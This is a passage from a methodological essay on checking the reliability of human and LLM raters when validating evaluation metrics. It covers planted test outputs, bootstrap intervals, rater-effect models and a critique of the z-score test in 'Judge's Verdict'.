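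The formulas also show when to stop a study. Raters can't be expected to agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, so a study that needs a correlation of 0.80 between raters should stop if their grades don't correlate at least 0.80 with their own earlier grades of the same texts. The two rounds of grading have to be far enough apart for raters to forget their first grades, or the correlation will be too high.

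Human raters often fall well short of that. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues collected the kappas from four years of the WMT translation contest, in which people ranked translations from best to worst.

| Year | Same rater twice | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2012 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 2013 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 2014 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

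Graham and colleagues ask whether anyone can trust a metric validated against human judgements with such low agreement. They doubt that the choice of agreement coefficient explains the low figures, since the raters agreed only weakly even with themselves.

Outside translation, data on how consistently human raters agree with themselves are rare. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) say such data are completely missing from existing benchmarks and urge researchers to collect them. They measured self-agreement in LLM judges by running three models three times on the same texts. When the judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their sources, Krippendorff's alpha across runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the judges chose the better of two conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order.

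On the summaries, taking the majority of a judge's three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off the models' randomness hurts accuracy. But for all three judges, accuracy without randomness was within about one standard deviation of the accuracy of an ordinary single run, so the evidence for majority votes is stronger than the evidence for randomness.

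A judge with no randomness always agrees with itself, even when it is wrong, so the suggestion that human self-agreement sets an upper limit on what to expect from an LLM judge can't be true in general.

### Plant outputs whose order is known

Self-agreement can't reveal a rater who makes the same mistake every time. Planted outputs can, because the researcher knows how their grades should compare.

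*Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) first described this method for translation. Crowd workers rated the fluency of translations on a 100-point line, in batches of 100. Each batch had 70 ordinary translations, 10 exact repeats, 10 damaged copies and 10 human translations. To damage a translation, the researchers copied two of its words to random places in the sentence. Between 40 and 60 other ratings separated each repeat, damaged copy or human translation from the ordinary translation it was paired with.

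A careful worker should give a repeated text nearly the same score both times and a damaged copy a clearly lower one. Graham and colleagues tested whether each worker's score differences were larger for damaged pairs than for repeated ones. Only 13.1% of workers passed a t-test at the usual 5% level, while 35.7% passed a rank-based test. With just ten pairs of each kind in a batch, a careful worker could easily fail, so a pass is more informative than a failure.

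When workers who passed the t-test scored the same item again, their scores differed by an average of 9.5 points, 4.5 points less than for workers overall. But the test did not work on a five-grade scale, where selecting workers with it raised their agreement with themselves by one percentage point and lowered their agreement with each other by 6.2 points.

On a short scale, it is simpler to count how often a rater grades the damaged copy below the original. Suppose a researcher plants 20 damaged copies and requires a rater to catch at least 13. A rater who notices 80% of such errors would pass 97% of the time, and one who notices 40% would pass 2% of the time. With ten copies and a minimum of seven, the pass rates are 88% and 5%.

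The errors introduced into a text to check raters also have to suit the task. A rater who is comparing claims with a reference answer can rightly ignore a repeated word, which only makes the sentence clumsy. A wrong number or a missing "not" is a better test.

Exact copies of the reference should always get the top grade. If a rater marks one down, either the rater isn't reading or the instructions are unclear. Grading them all correctly shows little about a rater, though, because copies are easy to recognise. A more revealing test includes both a copy of the reference with one false claim and a correct answer in completely different words. Those two items would have exposed Ruth and Omar's habit of rewarding familiar wording.

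If one rater fails, the researcher should have a replacement regrade the outputs. If most fail, the researcher should stop the study, because the instructions or the planted items are probably at fault.

### Look for one deviant rater

Next, the researcher should remove each rater in turn and recalculate agreement. In the Thai study, three examiners graded the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions, using official grading rules and a reference answer.

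| Grades included | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All three examiners | 0.36 |
| Without examiner A | 0.76 |
| Without examiner B | 0.22 |
| All three examiners, without three disputed answers | 0.73 |

Examiner A looks careless in these figures almost entirely because of three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that the reference treats as decisive. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The rules award 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing.

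Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran no pilot because they wanted to measure how much examiners differ when they have not discussed their grading. For a study meant to validate a metric, a pilot with one such answer would probably have exposed the gap.

If excluding one rater sharply raises agreement, the researcher should pause the study and read the outputs on which that rater and the others disagreed. Failing the planted items, for example, is a good reason to remove a rater, but disagreeing with the others isn't, because removing dissenters is bound to raise agreement.

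Keough's audit shows how checking raters can go wrong. Its first version reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71 among three human raters. Keough later withdrew the figure because the released data did not reproduce it. The figure seems to have come from an early draft that used 18 responses and the three raters left after a fourth, who agreed with no one, was excluded.

The final panel had five raters, including Keough and three of Keough's relatives. On a yes/no verdict, the average kappa between pairs was 0.58, or 0.52 if the one pair with an undefined kappa counts as zero. On the five-grade severity scale, it was 0.21. Part of that drop may come from near misses, which unweighted kappa treats as full disagreements. Still, a researcher who saw only the 0.58 might have trusted severity scores on which the raters hardly agreed.

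### Calculate agreement with a bootstrap interval

To calculate a bootstrap interval, a researcher draws outputs at random from the graded sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher then recalculates the coefficient and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The Thai examiners had an alpha of 0.36, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.71 from 5,000 repetitions. Three LLM judges had an alpha of 0.77 on the same answers, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.91. The intervals overlap, but the LLM judges' alpha was higher in 98.5% of the repetitions.

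Even these intervals are too narrow to support conclusions about other exam questions, because the three disputed answers come from one question and one gap in the rules. If there are enough questions, the researcher should resample whole questions, as with repeated outputs. Keough's 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, and Keough estimates they contain about as much information as 1,716 independent responses.

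The bootstrap also doesn't account for the choice of raters. Three raters are too few to resample, so it is more useful to report the results with each rater left out in turn.

Intervals are especially important when one grade is rare. Keough's LLM judge matched the human verdict on 95.9% of 73 responses, with a kappa of 0.78 (interval 0.42 to 1.00). People had marked only nine responses as sycophantic, and the judge missed three of them. Kappa would have been 0.69 if it had missed four and 0.86 if it had missed two. Agreement on the verdict also doesn't imply agreement on severity. The judge's severity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the average human scores.

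The study should stop if the lower end of the interval is below a minimum set in advance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores about safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system can be released or complies with the law. These numbers are conventions too, but a researcher who picks one beforehand can't adjust it to fit the result.

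*Judge's Verdict* reports an alpha of 0.79 for its raters, without an interval. With 1,994 independent answers, the margin of error would be about 0.02. That is enough for the first two of Caban's thresholds but not the third.

### Estimate rater effects and system differences together

A low coefficient doesn't show whether raters differ in harshness, read certain questions differently or grade at random. Dubois and colleagues estimate these effects in the same model as the difference between systems. The model gives each output a position on a hidden, continuous scale, and cutoffs on that scale turn positions into grades:

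position = overall average + rater effect + system effect + question effect

chance of grade j or lower = 1 / (1 + e^(position − cutoff j))

Suppose the cutoffs on a three-grade scale are −1 and 1, and an output is at 0.5 for an average rater. That rater gives it the top grade 38% of the time. For a rater who is one unit harsher, the output is at −0.5 and gets the top grade 18% of the time. The model estimates the cutoffs from the data, so the grades don't have to be equally spaced.

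The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior assumption about each effect and produces a range of plausible values. In one version, the effects for individual raters come from a shared distribution, so the model pulls its estimate for a rater with few grades towards the average for that type of rater. A researcher can also use the fitted model to simulate many sets of new grades and calculate alpha for each, which shows how uncertain alpha is.

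In a simulated example, alpha was below zero but rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each rater's general harshness or leniency. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences between raters, which the model could correct. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they don't show how well the model describes real raters.

The method needs raters who grade outputs from more than one system. If Ruth grades only system A and Ines grades only system B, the data can't separate Ines's harshness from B's quality, and the model's estimates will depend on its prior assumptions.

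Adding an effect for each combination of rater and system to the model can show that one rater favours a system more than another rater does. If those effects are about as large as the gap between the systems, the study should stop, because the choice of raters could decide which system wins. The model can't detect a preference that every rater shares, such as Ruth and Omar's, so planted outputs are still necessary.

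### Decide how many raters are needed

For a target reliability R and a single-rater reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

raters needed = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For the average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80, a study needs four raters if a single rater's reliability is 0.50, and ten if it is 0.29. *Judge's Verdict* had enough raters by this measure. If its alpha of 0.79 approximates the reliability of a single rater, its three raters' average rating has a reliability of about 0.92.

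When a researcher compares systems on a fixed budget, it is better to grade more outputs than to have more raters grade each output, as long as each rater grades a similar share of every system's outputs. Suppose the budget covers 600 grades per system, true quality has a variance of 0.6 and rater error has a variance of 0.2. If one rater grades each of 600 outputs, the system's average has a standard error of √(0.8 / 600) = 0.037. If three raters grade each of 200 outputs, it is √((0.6 + 0.2 / 3) / 200) = 0.058.

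When a metric is validated on individual outputs, noisy grades lower the noise ceiling, and grading more outputs doesn't raise it. A sensible compromise is to have every rater grade a shared subset and to divide the rest among them. Translation researchers use such shared subsets, called calibration sets, to study how raters differ, as in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*.

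Extra grades improve reliability less when they come from the same grader. Keough had four LLM judges score 1,200 responses three times each. Differences between responses explained 67.2% of the variance in the scores. Judges changing their own scores between runs accounted for 46% of the remaining variance, and differences between judges accounted for 54%. If those differences are independent, one score has a reliability of 0.67, three scores from one judge have 0.75, and one score from each of three judges has 0.86.

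If the study needs more raters than it can afford, it should stop or limit itself to comparing systems.

### Open the metric's scores last

By this point the researcher has decided which raters to keep, whether to merge grades, which outputs to exclude and which coefficient to use. Any of these choices could favour a metric, so the researcher should save the final grades and write down the planned analysis before looking at the metric's scores. If a problem turns up later, the researcher should report the results with and without the correction.

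Keough instead ran the LLM judge first, then had people grade the responses where its three votes varied most. That is a good way to look for the judge's mistakes. But because the judge's scores determined the sample, its agreement with people on those 73 responses doesn't show how well it would agree with them on the other 8,757.

### A z-score based on three pairs of raters

*Judge's Verdict* tests LLM judges in two steps. A judge must first have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade, and 36 of the 54 did. The second step compares the judge's average kappa with individual raters to the kappas between raters:

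z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between raters) / standard deviation of the kappas between raters

A judge with a z-score between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". The paper puts 23 judges in the first group, 4 in the second and all 27 in its top tier. The second step is at least a fair comparison, because it measures both judges and people against individual raters.

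The first step made no difference to the result. All 18 judges that failed it had z-scores of −2.38 or lower, so they would have failed the second step anyway.

The standard deviation is the weak point because it is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair among the three raters. Even if those numbers were independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 7.7 times the calculated one. They aren't independent, because each rater belongs to two of the pairs.

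The test is also easier to pass when the raters' kappas vary more, so one deviant rater could make a mediocre judge look human-like. If the three kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with an average of 0.79 has a z-score of −1.2 and fails. If they are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, a worse judge with an average of 0.76 has a z-score of −0.98 and passes.

The published z-scores also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801. Six judges have kappas below that average but positive z-scores, and the z-scores change sign at a kappa of about 0.78. GPT-4o has a slightly lower kappa than Llama 3.1 8B (0.728 against 0.730) but a much higher z-score (−1.55 against −2.73), which is impossible if both z-scores are calculated with the same average and standard deviation. *Judge's Verdict* describes the human average and standard deviation as changing with the judge under test, but its formula for them uses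 only the human raters' grades.

The "super-consistent" label is doubtful too. Those four judges' kappas are only 0.003 to 0.012 above the human average, and a single kappa from 1,994 answers has a standard error of about 0.011 if the grades are equally common. The paper leaves open whether such judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties, but a judge can get a high z-score just by making fewer random errors than a person.

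A bootstrap interval for the difference between the judge's average kappa and the raters' would be a better test. It would use all 1,994 answers to measure the uncertainty, instead of three pairs of raters.

### What researchers report in practice

Many studies publish too little for readers to carry out any of these checks. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The sample wasn't random. Caban picked papers from nine categories, including papers with mismatched coefficients and failures in safety-critical work, so the 47% is not an estimate for the whole field.

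Some of the 26 also had little to report, because several well-known benchmarks score agents with a fixed program and so have no second rater to compare. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating. If all five are among the 26, excluding them lowers the figure to 21 of 50, or 42%.

Caban checked the coding by having three LLMs classify the same papers. Caban and the LLMs largely agreed on which coefficient each paper used (alpha = 0.83), but agreed much less on whether papers used coefficients properly (alpha = 0.55). Their estimates of the share of papers that misused coefficients ranged from 61% to 84%, and Caban's was 80%. The count of 26 is therefore much better supported than the claim that most papers misuse coefficients.

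The LLM coders also had to quote the sentence supporting each classification, and 8% to 10% of those quotations did not appear in the papers. Any study that uses LLMs as raters can easily check for this by searching the source text for each quotation.

Caban lists *Judge's Verdict* among the papers with a mismatched coefficient because it averages Cohen's kappa over pairs of raters who graded the same answers. The choice of coefficient makes little practical difference here. The average kappa was 0.80, and *Judge's Verdict* also reports the two coefficients Caban would prefer, both 0.79. The unstable standard deviation is a more serious fault.

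### When disagreement should stay

Some disagreement remains after every check because the instructions allow more than one reading. Averaging can then produce a grade that no rater supports. In the Thai exam, the examiners gave one disputed answer 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. An LLM judge that gave it 5.5 would look almost perfect against that average, even though the closest examiner's grade was 7.

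Researchers often settle such disagreements by discussion or by asking another expert to decide. This is appropriate when the grades need a common rule. A bar exam has to treat candidates alike, so someone with authority should decide how many points to deduct for a missing citation, and the raters should regrade the affected answers. Without such a rule, choosing one reading would hide a real difference between qualified people, so the researcher should keep both sets of grades and report how well the metric matches each.

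A minority grade still needs evidence that it reflects an interpretation of the instructions rather than a mistake. The rater should be able to point to the instruction that supports the grade and should give a similar grade again later. Examiner A treated all three answers with the missing citation alike, which suggests a consistent rule. But nobody asked A to regrade them, and three answers to one question are a small sample.

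Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 LLM judges grade the disputed answers. None reproduced A's grades, and they classify 22 as leaning towards B and C. They used a loose threshold for this, an average grade of at least 5. Only 16 judges averaged between 6 and 8, the range B and C used.

The study warns that researchers who choose the judge that best matches a panel will usually get one that shares the majority's reading. That is likely whenever a panel is lopsided, but one examiner out of three is weak evidence of how common A's reading is. LLM judges have a serious blind spot if a third of examiners share it, but their grades may simply reflect normal practice if only one in fifty does.

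A study can also preserve legitimate disagreement by asking raters for every grade they would accept, as well as the one they prefer. Ruth might prefer a 2 for the ice answer but accept a 1, while Omar accepts only a 1. Both would then accept a metric's grade of 1. Since a rater who accepts every grade can never disagree with anyone, the study should report how many grades each rater accepts on average.
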